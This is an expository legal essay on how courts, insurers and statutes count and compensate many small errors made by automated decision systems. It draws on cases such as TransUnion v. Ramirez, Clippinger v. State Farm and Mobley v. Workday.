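*Clay* does not bind Illinois courts, which have final authority over Illinois law. The state's appellate courts had not addressed the question when the law firm Thompson Coburn wrote *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*. Even so, experts expected the ruling to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). Thompson Coburn adds that counting per scan or per person may also affect which court hears a case, because federal courts generally take large class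 actions only if more than $5 million is at stake. At $1,000 a scan, a hundred workers who each scanned 51 times would exceed that amount, but at $1,000 a person, the class would need more than 5,000 workers.

Suppose a similar statute, with $1,000 per violation, applied to System A. As before, 100,000 people file 100 claims each, and A gets 1% of them wrong, at a cost of $20 million. The table shows what A's operator could owe in each of two cases, one where the errors are unrelated and one where they all fall on the same 1,000 people.

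| What counts as a violation | Unrelated errors | Same 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Every wrong decision | $100 million | $100 million |
| Every person with at least one wrong decision | about $63 million | $1 million |

The top row is plausible. BIPA makes it a violation to collect biometric data without consent, even if no harm follows. If a statute required operators to tell people that a machine was deciding their claims, and A's operator never did, all ten million decisions would be violations, including the 9.9 million correct ones.

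The bottom row shows a problem with copying Illinois's solution. Counting people works well for fingerprints because the thousandth scan adds little to the harm of the first, but A's hundredth wrong refusal costs its victim another $200. If the errors fall on 1,000 people, each loses $20,000 and gets $1,000, so the people wrongly refused most often lose the most from the cap. BIPA reduces this problem by letting people claim their actual loss if it is larger, but they then have to prove that loss, which the set sum was meant to make unnecessary.

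B's crash is one violation under any of these ways of counting. At $1,000 per violation, it would add only $1,000 to the ordinary damages the operator owes the victims.

### What an insurance policy treats as one loss

Insurers have long argued over how to count events. A liability policy usually has a *deductible*, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, and a *limit*, the most that the insurer will pay. Both often apply per occurrence. Suppose A's operator repays the full $20 million under a policy with a $1 million deductible and a $10 million limit. If the errors are one occurrence, the insurer pays $10 million, just as it would for B's crash. If they are 100,000 occurrences, the insurer pays nothing, because each $200 loss is far below the deductible.

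Something very similar happened to the British bank TSB, whose salespeople gave customers bad advice about pensions. The bank paid more than £125 million in compensation to about 22,000 customers. Its insurance had a deductible of £1 million for each claim, far more than any one customer received. The policy allowed claims to be combined if they resulted from a single act or omission, or from a related series of acts or omissions. TSB argued that all the claims resulted from its failure to train and supervise its staff. In *Lloyds TSB v Lloyds Bank Group Insurance* (2003), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the relevant acts were the separate failures to advise each customer properly. The claims therefore couldn't be combined, and the insurers didn't have to pay.

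A's operator might do better under the same wording. TSB's salespeople each gave their own bad advice, whereas A has one rule that someone wrote and someone else approved. An insurer could still argue that the operator is liable for refusing each claim rather than for writing the rule, so the result would depend heavily on the policy's wording. Most US courts group losses by their cause, and the standard American general liability policy defines an occurrence to include "continuous or repeated exposure to substantially the same general harmful conditions". New York courts tend to look at how close the losses were in time and place. A's errors, spread over a year and a whole country, would probably be one occurrence in most US courts but many in New York.

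Policyholders gain from counting more occurrences when each loss is larger than the per-occurrence limit. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued that two planes meant two occurrences, since the insurance paid up to about $3.5 billion for each. The litigation ended with the attacks counted as one occurrence under some policies and two under others, because the insurers had agreed to different wording. It is also unclear whether the errors caused by a faulty rule count as one occurrence or many.

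A policy limit caps what an insurer pays for one policyholder's losses, but not the total it pays when the same fault affects many policyholders. If 1,000 operators use one vendor's system, and each has a $10 million policy with the same insurer, one bad update could cost that insurer $10 billion. Insurance depends on most policyholders not having a loss in the same year, but correlated errors can cause losses for many of them at once. Car crashes are much easier to insure, because one driver's mistake has little to do with another's.

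This is one reason insurers began to exclude AI from their policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurers also said the models' outputs were too hard to predict. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

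Verisk's exclusions would matter little for System A, because they apply to general liability policies, which mostly cover injuries and damaged property, and because A may simply be a set of rules. Berkley's exclusion is much broader. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI and is meant for policies that cover professional mistakes, where A's operator would look for cover. An operator whose policy had that exclusion would have to pay for A's errors itself, whether they counted as one event or many.

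### When a pattern of failures is a defect

US recall law avoids most of these disputes because it doesn't require anyone to pick out a single event. In the early 1970s the government wanted General Motors to recall pickup trucks whose wheels had been collapsing. GM said the wheels were sound and owners had overloaded the trucks, often with camper bodies. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if it is subject to a "significant number of failures" in normal operation. The court included failures from ordinary, foreseeable misuse and excluded those from age and wear.

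A significant number only has to be more than trivial, and it need not be a large share of the vehicles. The court said this depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and how important the part is to safety. The government does not have to find out why the part fails, because the part's record on the road can be enough. Nobody has to have been hurt either. Waymo, for example, recalled its software over its behavior around school buses without reporting a collision.

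Applying this test to System A would mean comparing its 1% error rate with those of similar systems and of human clerks, and considering how much the decisions matter to claimants. A regulator could make its case from the figures alone, without finding a claimant willing to sue or explaining what was wrong with the rule. The regulator would have to prove the pattern of errors, so it wouldn't matter that each error looks trivial on its own.

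No such law currently applies to A. Recall law covers vehicles and their equipment, and the defect must create an unreasonable risk to safety, so it wouldn't cover a system that only loses people money. A recall also only requires the manufacturer to notify owners and fix the fault for free, and doesn't compensate anyone for earlier failures. Under a similar law, A's operator would have to correct the rule but could still keep the $20 million.

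Recall law is stricter than the EU's draft guidance about failures disclosed in advance. Under the draft guidance, a vendor that documents a 1% error rate can argue that its system is performing as described. Under recall law, a truck maker would have to recall its trucks even if the owner's manual said that one wheel in a hundred would collapse.

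## How small an injury a court will hear

A claimant who has lost $200 because of System A may never get a judge to consider whether the operator did something wrong. The law may not recognize the loss as an injury, or the claim may not be worth bringing. Either problem can arise without the other. A US federal court will accept that a person who has lost $2 has suffered an injury, although almost nobody would sue over it. But it may turn away someone whom a company has falsely labeled a possible terrorist in its files, even if a statute sets damages of up to $1,000 for the mistake.

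### What it costs to claim $200

Suppose a claimant has a 70% chance of winning $200 from A's operator, which makes the claim worth $140 on average. Filing a civil case in a US federal court costs about $400. The loser usually has to refund that fee, but each side generally pays its own lawyer, and ten hours at $300 an hour costs $3,000. Even a claimant who was certain to win would end up $2,800 worse off. This is a *negative-value claim*, which would cost more to bring alone than the claimant could recover.

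Small claims courts, where people can sue without a lawyer, make suing much cheaper. Say the fee is $40, refunded to winners, and the claimant spends eight hours on the case. Suing over the claim is then worthwhile only for people who value their time at less than $16 an hour. They would also have to explain what was wrong with a rule they have probably never seen.

The operator has much more at stake than the claimant. If a judge finds the rule unlawful, another 99,999 people may ask for their money, so the operator could sensibly spend $50,000 to defeat a $200 claim. It could also pay the first few claimants quietly and keep the rule.

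Most of these people would not sue at all without a class action. As the American judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004, "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". If a class action for all 100,000 people costs $2 million, each person's share is $20, so a claim worth $140 is well worth bringing.

A legislature can also make small claims worth bringing by raising what the winner gets. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that willfully breaks the rules on credit files owes each affected consumer either their actual loss or $100 to $1,000, plus legal fees and possibly punitive damages. These awards largely remove the second barrier, but Congress has less power over the first.

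### False terrorist alerts on credit files

Federal courts can hear a case only if the person suing has *standing*, which requires a real, particular injury. The leading decision applying this requirement to automated errors is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, sold businesses an add-on that warned them if a customer might be on the Treasury Department's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Its software compared only first and last names, and thousands of law-abiding Americans share a name with somebody on the list.

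Sergio Ramirez discovered that he was one of them when he tried to buy a Nissan Maxima in February 2011. The dealer ran a credit check, and a salesman refused to sell him the car, saying he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought it instead, and he canceled a trip to Mexico. TransUnion already knew about the problem because it had lost an earlier case to Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, whom it had matched with a Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. After that case, it began requiring an exact match of names and calling each result a "potential match", but Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that it still did not compare birth dates.

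Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had asked for their credit files over about seven months and received similar letters. All of them had an alert on file, but the two sides agreed that TransUnion had sent only 1,853 people's reports to businesses in that period. A jury awarded each person about $7,300, or $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced the total to $40 million.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 had standing to sue over the accuracy of their files. The majority required an injury closely related to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognized. It found that telling a car dealer that a customer may be a terrorist is close enough to defamation. The other 6,332 people did not qualify because defamation requires that somebody else receive the statement. The majority compared their files to an insulting letter left in the writer's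 desk drawer. At the appeals court's rate per person, the ruling reduces the total from $40 million to about $9 million.

The 6,332 also argued that they had faced a serious risk that TransUnion would send out the alerts. The majority compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver. If she arrives safely, she has no reason to sue. A risk can justify a court order to prevent the harm, but damages require something more, such as distress at learning about the risk. Nobody had shown that the 6,332 knew about their alerts.

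They came closer to succeeding with the argument that many of the 6,332 had probably had an alert sent out in the other 39 months. The agreed figures covered only seven of the 46 months for which they were claiming, and people tend to request their own credit file when they are about to borrow. If the chance of an alert had been the same in each seven-month period and independent of the others, about 81% of the class would have had one sent out at some point. The true figure may be lower, because the class consisted of people who were paying attention to their credit in the seven months counted. The majority called the argument serious but said that the lawyers could have contacted these people and asked. That is fair as a matter of proof, but the expense of contacting thousands of people one by one can make small claims unaffordable.

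Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that courts had for centuries heard claims from people whose private rights had been violated, without requiring proof of further harm. He also asked how much risk would be enough, if sending out nearly a quarter of the class's reports in seven months was not. Justice Elena Kagan questioned why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. On the facts of this case, the dissenters seem to have the better argument about risk.

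The test concerns the kind of harm, not its size. The majority wrote that physical and monetary harms readily qualify, so System A's claimants would have standing whether they lost $200 or $2. Claimants who lost nothing would have more trouble. Suppose A wrongly flags a claim as possible fraud, but a clerk overrules it and pays on time. If the flag never leaves the operator's files, the claimant is in the same position as the 6,332.

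The ruling also limits the very large totals that come from counting every automated decision as a violation, such as the $10 billion that A's operator could owe for never telling people that a machine was deciding their claims. In federal court, people whose claims A decided correctly would now have to show that not being told had harmed them, and most of them probably couldn't.

State courts don't have to follow the federal rule on standing, even in cases about federal law. Justice Thomas suggested that TransUnion's victory might therefore be pyrrhic, since people like the 6,332 could sue in state court and the company couldn't move the case to federal court. Some states have similar limits, but others, including Illinois, don't.

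### Somebody else's medical records

Even when an error is of the right kind, each member of a large group may have to show that it happened to them. Judge Sidney Thomas (2026) addressed this problem for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in *Healy v. Milliman, Inc*. Milliman sells life insurers automated reports on applicants' medical histories. It finds about 87% of the information by social security number. For the rest it uses names, birth dates, zip codes and gender, and sometimes accepts near matches, such as nicknames or reversed first and last names. It includes these records in the report even if their social security number differs from the applicant's.

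The reports flag each condition green, yellow or red, using criteria the insurer chose. A red flag means the insurer should turn the applicant down without further review. James Healy, who was in good health, applied for life insurance in April 2020. Milliman's report included another person's records and red flags for liver disease, diabetes and other conditions, and the insurer rejected him. He contacted Milliman repeatedly, but it failed to correct the report promptly.

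Healy sued for everyone whose report contained someone else's information. To find them, he identified 311,226 reports that had a conflicting social security number and at least one yellow or red flag. If Milliman broke the law willfully and each report concerned a different person, the fixed damages alone would total $31 million to $311 million.

Milliman replied that a conflicting number doesn't prove the records belong to a stranger. A wife's prescriptions might be filed under her husband's number because his insurance covers her, or a clerk might have swapped two digits. The trial judge agreed and dismissed this part of the case, because Healy had no direct evidence that the other people's reports were wrong.

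The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in January 2026, although it accepted part of Milliman's argument. Healy had wanted to leave the question of who was injured until the court was ready to distribute money. The judges held that in a suit for damages, unnamed class members need evidence of standing earlier, at *summary judgment*, the stage before trial at which a judge can dismiss claims that no reasonable jury could accept. But circumstantial evidence can be enough, so Healy had to show only that a jury could reasonably infer from a conflicting number that the records were the wrong person's, not that this was necessarily so. The judges took no view on whether the evidence met that standard and sent the case back for the trial judge to decide.

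System A's claimants can work with this rule, since the evidence they can get is usually a pattern in the operator's records. With full logs, they could identify exactly who lost money. If the operator has kept incomplete logs, they have to rely on inference, as Healy did, and the operator can argue that its own poor records make the inference unreliable.

### Classes that include uninjured people

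If 5% of Healy's 311,226 reports turn out to be accurate, about 15,600 class members have no injury, and nobody knows which ones. Under TransUnion, a federal court can't award them damages. The decision left open whether a court can *certify* a class that still includes them, meaning allow the case to go ahead on everyone's behalf.

The Supreme Court took up this question in *Labcorp v. Davis*. Labcorp, a medical testing company, had installed check-in kiosks that blind patients could not use without help. The class consisted of blind people in California who had visited a Labcorp center with a kiosk and been unable to use it because of their disability. Labcorp argued that many of them had never wanted to use a kiosk, and that identifying those who had would take thousands of small trials. The patients replied that the court could sort this out later, when deciding what each person should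 get. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *Supreme Court Considers Whether Federal Courts May Certify Class Actions*, reported that the justices spent much of the hearing instead on whether Labcorp had appealed against the right order.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding it, which left the appeals courts split. Orrick's *Supreme Court Declines to Resolve Circuit Split* (2025) describes their three positions. The Second and Eighth Circuits don't allow a class with any uninjured members. The First and D.C. Circuits allow a very small number. In 2019, for example, the D.C. Circuit found that 12.7% was too many. The Ninth and Eleventh Circuits allow a class unless a large number of its members are uninjured. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented from the dismissal, would have adopted the strictest position, partly because classes "overinflated with uninjured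 members" can pressure businesses into settling.

The Court had another chance to settle the disagreement in a case about Actos, a diabetes drug. Tens of thousands of insurers and other payers accuse Takeda and Eli Lilly of selling it without disclosing a link to bladder cancer. The companies said that the class included unharmed payers and that there was no workable way to exclude them. Takeda and Lilly (2026) reminded the justices that they had twice agreed to settle the disagreement and had not done so. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also asked the Court to take the case. The justices refused in a single line on March 23, 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026). Such a refusal doesn't endorse the lower court's decision, so the three positions remain.

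When the supermarket chain Fred Meyer tried to rely on the Second Circuit's rule that May, the Ninth Circuit (2026) answered that one named plaintiff with standing is enough for certification. Beisner, Parasharami and colleagues, who defend companies, still argue in *The Class Action Chronicle* that if every class member needs evidence of injury before trial, a court should first ask whether separating the injured from the uninjured would dominate the case.

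These differences could decide whether a class action over System A goes ahead. Suppose the system's faulty rule refused 100,000 claims, 3,000 of which a correct rule would also have refused. The class could probably proceed in the Ninth Circuit, and it might in the First. In the Second, the claimants would have to define the class to exclude those 3,000, which may be impossible before they have seen the operator's data. If they can't, the other 97,000 could lose their only realistic remedy, since almost none of them would sue alone.

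### Europe and Britain

European Union data protection law sets no minimum level of harm for compensation. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to favor, based on social and demographic data. One man who had not consented was upset to learn that it had linked him to a particular party. He claimed €1,000, although the postal service had not shared the result with anyone. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach of the data protection rules does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The person must prove that the breach caused damage, but the damage can be emotional, and national courts can't require it to reach a certain level of seriousness.

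American and European courts therefore both require more than a breach, but they differ on what else a person must show. In the EU, the 6,332 people in TransUnion's files could have claimed for the distress of finding the alert, even if nobody outside the company had seen it. They would still have had to prove that distress, and many might have struggled to do so.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in November 2024, holding that losing control of personal data is itself a form of damage, even if the loss is brief and nobody misuses the data. In that case, outsiders had fed random phone numbers into a Facebook tool for finding friends, matched them with profiles, and collected data on about 533 million users, which later appeared online. The court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate when a person has suffered no other harm. Paying that to all of the roughly six million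 Germans affected would cost about €600 million. But few people will go to court for €100, particularly if they risk having to pay the other side's costs.

In Britain, a very large claim failed because of both barriers. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, accused Google of secretly tracking over four million iPhone users in England and Wales in 2011 and 2012. He proposed a standard payment for each user, and one suggested figure, £750, would have brought the total to more than £3 billion. He didn't try to show how the tracking had affected each person, because that would have made the case too expensive to run. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected the claim for lack of this evidence. It held that the law then in force required proof of financial loss or distress, and that loss of control over personal data was not enough. It also noted that the group could include people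 who had been tracked only trivially.

The Court of Appeal was more receptive to small claims in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025). A pension administrator had mailed the benefit statements of more than 750 current and former police officers to out-of-date addresses. Several hundred sued, many of them fearing that a stranger might misuse the information. The High Court threw out all but 14 of the claims because the other officers could not show that anyone had opened their letters. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that mishandling the data could be unlawful whether or not anyone read it, that a claim does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, and that fear of misuse can count as damage if it is well founded. It sent the cases back to the High Court to consider whether each officer's fear was reasonable.

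The EU's 1985 directive on defective products did not apply its strict liability rules to property damage below €500. The new Product Liability Directive removes that minimum for products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software as a product. Suppose a bad update to a smart freezer spoils €80 worth of food in each of 50,000 homes. The maker would owe nothing for this €4 million loss under the old directive, but each household would have a claim under the new one. British law still has a £275 minimum. The new directive does not help System A's claimants, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

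### Whether there should be a minimum

The best case for a threshold begins with the unharmed people who could sue without one. The majority in TransUnion imagined a law that gave every American $100 from any business that broke a pollution rule anywhere in the country. Over 300 million people could claim, so a single breach could cost more than $30 billion, most of it payable to people who had never been near the pollution. Private lawyers, whom voters can't remove, would also decide which laws to enforce and how hard. And large totals can force companies to settle weak cases. A company with a 5% chance of losing $1 billion faces an expected loss of $50 million, so it may pay much of that to end a case it would probably win.

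The case against a threshold is that it applies to each person's loss, while the operator keeps the total. If System A rounds ten million payments down by $2, the operator gains $20 million. If courts ignored losses under $10, the operator could keep all of it, and could work this out in advance. Something similar may have happened in TransUnion. The company charged businesses extra for reports with the alerts, and Justice Thomas complained that it might now keep much of what it had earned from them.

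A minimum amount is also a poor answer to the problems its supporters describe. Trivial suits by individuals are already rare because they cost too much. Ruinous totals mostly come from fixed damages far larger than the loss. Legislators can lower those damages or, as Illinois did, limit how often they apply, without shutting out people who have lost money.

Requiring some real harm is easier to justify than requiring a large one, at least where a public body can act against breaches that harm nobody in particular. The TransUnion majority assumed that the government would do this, but a regulator can only pursue what it knows about, and people often don't report errors that are too small to sue over.

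## When one algorithm lets many people sue together

System A's claimants can rarely afford to sue alone, so they usually need a court to let a few of them sue for everyone. A court may refuse even when the operator applied the same faulty rule to all of them, which seems ideal for a joint case. In April 2026 a US appeals court refused to let the owners of 90,000 cars sue together, even though their insurer had used a single adjustment in every valuation.

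### The US requirements, applied to System A

In US federal courts, a class that wants damages has to meet six requirements under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A's claimants should have little trouble with four of them. The class must be too large for everyone to join the case individually (*numerosity*), and courts often accept 40 people as enough. The named claimants must have much the same claim as the rest (*typicality*) and no conflict of interest with them (*adequacy*). Someone who lost $200 would be a poor representative for people who lost $10,100, because she might be happy with a quick settlement of $200 each. A class action must also be a better way to resolve the dispute than the alternatives (*superiority*), and most $200 claims would otherwise never be brought.

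Many courts reject class definitions such as "everyone whom System A wrongly refused", because nobody can tell who belongs until the case is over. If the operator won, the class would have no members and the judgment would bind nobody. Defining the class as "everyone whose claim this rule refused" avoids the problem, but it includes some people whom a correct rule would also have refused.

The two remaining requirements are usually the hardest to meet. The class must share at least one important question (*commonality*), and the shared questions must outweigh those specific to each member (*predominance*).

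The leading case on commonality is *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). Betty Dukes and other employees sued the retailer on behalf of about 1.5 million women, alleging that it paid them less than men and promoted them less often. Wal-Mart had left most of these decisions to local managers. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the women could not sue as a class. Their claims had to share a question whose answer would settle something central to all of them "in one stroke". Because thousands of managers had used their own judgment, the answer to whether Wal-Mart had discriminated could differ from one woman to the next. The women's own expert could not say whether stereotypes had influenced 0.5% of the decisions or 95%.

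Wal-Mart's managers resemble the thousand clerks who might do System A's work by hand. System A's operator can't use Wal-Mart's defense, because it replaced the clerks with one rule. *Dukes* repeated an earlier statement that applicants could clearly show a common question if an employer had given them all the same biased test.

Predominance is harder to show, and it depends on what the operator did wrong. If the law forbids the rule itself, the operator wronged everyone it applied the rule to, and one trial can establish that. If the law only requires the operator to pay each person the right amount, proving that the rule is bad doesn't prove that any particular person got too little, so somebody has to check each person's result.

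### One adjustment and 90,000 cars

State Farm, a large American insurer, promises to pay the "actual cash value" of a customer's car if an accident destroys it. In Tennessee it relied on reports from Audatex, a company that uses a database to find similar cars for sale. Audatex reduced the advertised prices of those cars in its calculations, on the theory that most buyers haggle.

Jessica Clippinger lost her 2017 Dodge minivan in a crash in 2019. State Farm's valuation report listed four similar vans at $15,800 to $18,803, deducted $790 to $940 from each for haggling, adjusted for mileage and features, and arrived at $14,490. She accepted that amount but later sued, arguing that online price comparison has left dealers little room to negotiate and that State Farm's data exaggerated how often buyers got a discount. If her van was typical, the haggling deduction saved State Farm roughly $78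 million on the 90,000 vehicles in the class.

In *Clippinger v. State Farm Auto. Ins. Co.* (2026), the full Sixth Circuit voted ten to seven to reverse a trial judge's decision to allow a class action. The plan had been to recalculate every report without the haggling adjustment and pay each owner the difference.

The majority was willing to assume that the class shared the question of whether the adjustment reflects how people really buy used cars, which has the same answer for everyone. But State Farm had promised a fair price, not a particular method of finding it. Even if the adjustment was too large on average, some owners may have received fair value, perhaps because another part of the report was generous or because a similar car really did sell at a discount. A jury would therefore have to value each car, which would take 45 years at one hour per car, eight hours a day and 250 days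 a year.

The majority used Clippinger's own case as an example. After she sued, State Farm used its right under the policy to have appraisers settle the value. Their initial figures were $14,432, about $17,757 and $18,476, and the last prevailed. State Farm had overpaid her by $58 according to the lowest figure, but owed her almost $4,000 more according to the highest, over four times the haggling adjustment. The trial judge's formula could therefore have shortchanged other owners as well as stopping State Farm from defending itself. A federal statute bars procedural rules from taking away anyone's substantive rights, and the majority held that the formula would do so.

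Judge Julia Gibbons, writing for the seven dissenters, pointed out that Clippinger accepted everything in State Farm's valuations except this one step. If the rest is right, removing the improper deduction gives the right figure. She also rejected the idea that a generous adjustment elsewhere could cancel out the improper one. If the generous adjustment was justified, State Farm should have made it anyway, so the total is still too low. State Farm conceded that the majority's approach could prevent a class action even against an insurer that valued cars by throwing darts at a board or asking orangutans to choose.

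The dissent's best evidence came from Arkansas, where a class had already taken State Farm to trial over the same adjustment. In June 2025 the jury found that State Farm had broken its contract with every member, and that damages should equal the effect of the adjustment. The judge set aside about two weeks for any individual hearings that might be needed. The two sides then settled, and the judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in March 2026. The jury also decided that owners could dispute a valuation they had already accepted. Judge John Bush, who voted with the Sixth Circuit majority, thought Tennessee law would not allow that.

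The majority probably read the policy correctly, since State Farm promised a value and not a method. But the majority's reasoning lets an insurer of hard-to-value property take a little too much off every claim. The Arkansas case also suggests that most of the remaining disputes may settle once a jury has ruled on the adjustment, so the choice isn't only between one formula and 90,000 full trials.

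Five other appeals courts had already refused similar classes. The exceptions involved an insurer's rule that was itself unlawful. A Washington State regulation banned haggling adjustments, so the Ninth Circuit allowed a class there, with damages equal to the deduction. The Sixth Circuit had earlier allowed one for Kentucky homeowners after State Farm deducted labor costs that state law did not let it deduct. Kentucky law also treated any overestimate elsewhere as a mistake in the customer's favor, so State Farm couldn't use it as a defense. These insurers' calculations were much like the one in Tennessee, but Tennessee had not banned the deduction.

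System A's claimants may not need such a ban if the right answer is easy to compute. Suppose A decides benefit claims based on income, household size and dates. If the operator has full logs, rerunning the claims gives each person's correct result. Each result is still a separate question, but these questions hardly dominate the case. If A instead decides whether patients need a treatment, a doctor may have to review every file. So claimants will find it easier to sue together over decisions that suit automation than over those that call for human judgment, where automation is arguably more dangerous.

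Mortgage borrowers can find it harder to sue together. According to Beisner and colleagues, the Fourth Circuit rejected a damages class against Navy Federal Credit Union in 2026, before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The borrowers had applied for different loans under different states' laws, with different outcomes. A class that only asks a court to stop the use of a rule avoids much of this difficulty because nobody has to calculate individual damages, but such an order doesn't pay anyone for past errors.

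### Health insurers that promised a doctor's decision

Patients suing two American health insurers have argued that the insurers' use of software was itself wrongful. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota over nH Predict, software that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving the hospital. They allege that the company used it to stop paying for nursing care that doctors had recommended. UnitedHealth says the software is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

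The families' most widely reported allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, at least 0.18% of denials were wrong. The true rate could be far higher, but people who appeal may not be typical.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them, but let the claims for breach of contract continue. UnitedHealth said in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the families argue that it broke this promise by letting software decide. A court can compare the promise with what the company did without asking how many days of care each patient needed. Damages are harder to decide, because a patient may have lost nothing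 if a doctor would also have refused coverage. The judge decided only whether the case could continue, and did not find that the software had wrongly denied anyone care.

Cigna patients who sued in California in July 2023 make a similar argument. Cigna's PxDx system checks whether a test or procedure matches the patient's diagnosis, and sends mismatches to a doctor to deny. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors used it to deny over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The patients say their plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and that signing a batch of denials doesn't meet that requirement. Cigna describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool that speeds up payments.

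Some plaintiffs in this litigation have had to drop out because the software had not denied their claims. Patients can easily be wrong about this, because a denial letter need not say how the insurer reached its decision. Only the insurer's records can show who belongs in the class, so the patients depend heavily on how many of those records the judge orders the insurer to produce during *discovery*, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence.

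### Applicants who shared a vendor

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether people can sue a vendor together when hundreds of employers made the final decisions. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and been turned down every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability, which Workday denies.

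Workday first argued that it isn't an employer, but federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand over to it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. She gave the example of a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers who buy the tool don't know this, so they haven't discriminated intentionally, and apparently no one would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the law covers the vendor.

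Judge Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a human contractor doing the same job. But a vendor whose product only applies the employer's own criteria, as a spreadsheet might, would not be liable as an agent. She rejected Mobley's separate claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds workers for employers. She assumed his allegations were true for the ruling, so he still has to prove that employers delegated these decisions.

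Suppose 500 operators share System A and each wrongly refuses 200 people. Each operator could face a small lawsuit, or more likely none. If this reading of the law holds up, though, the vendor could face one lawsuit from all 100,000 people.

In May 2025 Mobley won permission to notify other applicants aged 40 and over. His age claim follows rules that Congress borrowed from wage law, not the ordinary class action procedure. Under these rules, people have to opt in and need only be "similarly situated". Judges apply this test twice. First they decide whether to send out notices, looking mainly at the allegations. Later they look at the evidence, and can break up the group.

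In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin found that Mobley had identified a single policy, Workday's use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen people. Mobley alleges *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. Statistics about the whole group can prove this. Workday objected that applicants had different qualifications, that employers could switch the AI off, and that its effects might vary between employers. The judge replied that the proposed group of plaintiffs included only people the AI had assessed, that they all had the same complaint of having to compete on unequal terms, and that whether a particular person deserved a particular job could be decided later.

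On this theory, the wrong is the use of the rule, so even an unqualified applicant can ask the court to stop it. Individual circumstances matter again when someone asks for money, because an applicant who would never have got the job may have lost nothing. Judge Lin suggested first deciding whether Workday was liable, then assessing damages person by person.

Workday also warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. The judge said this figure did not account for the limits in the group's definition, and that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. In July 2025 she extended the group to people assessed by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and in December she approved a plan for sending notices, according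 to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

Private suits like this one have become more important because the federal government has withdrawn from this kind of enforcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), an April 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department and the federal employment regulator to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws.

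Workday has lost most of the legal arguments since then. On March 6, 2026, Judge Lin held that applicants as well as employees can bring disparate impact claims under the age law, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have disagreed, HR Dive (2026) reported. She dismissed some claims under California law but let the plaintiffs rewrite them. They added the allegation that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and on June 22 she allowed those claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also held that Workday's liability under California law rests on its own conduct and doesn't depend on its customers' liability. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective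 Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026).

The factual questions are still open. The plaintiffs are now asking for ordinary class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which must satisfy Rule 23 in full. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed this request and also asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of those people. Workday also says that the three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each employer chooses whether and how to use them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages.

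Workday's argument about settings is essentially Wal-Mart's defense. If every employer configures the software differently, there may be no single rule to challenge, just as Wal-Mart's managers followed no single rule. This gives vendors a reason to offer many settings, whether or not customers change them. The court will need to know how much the settings affected the scores.

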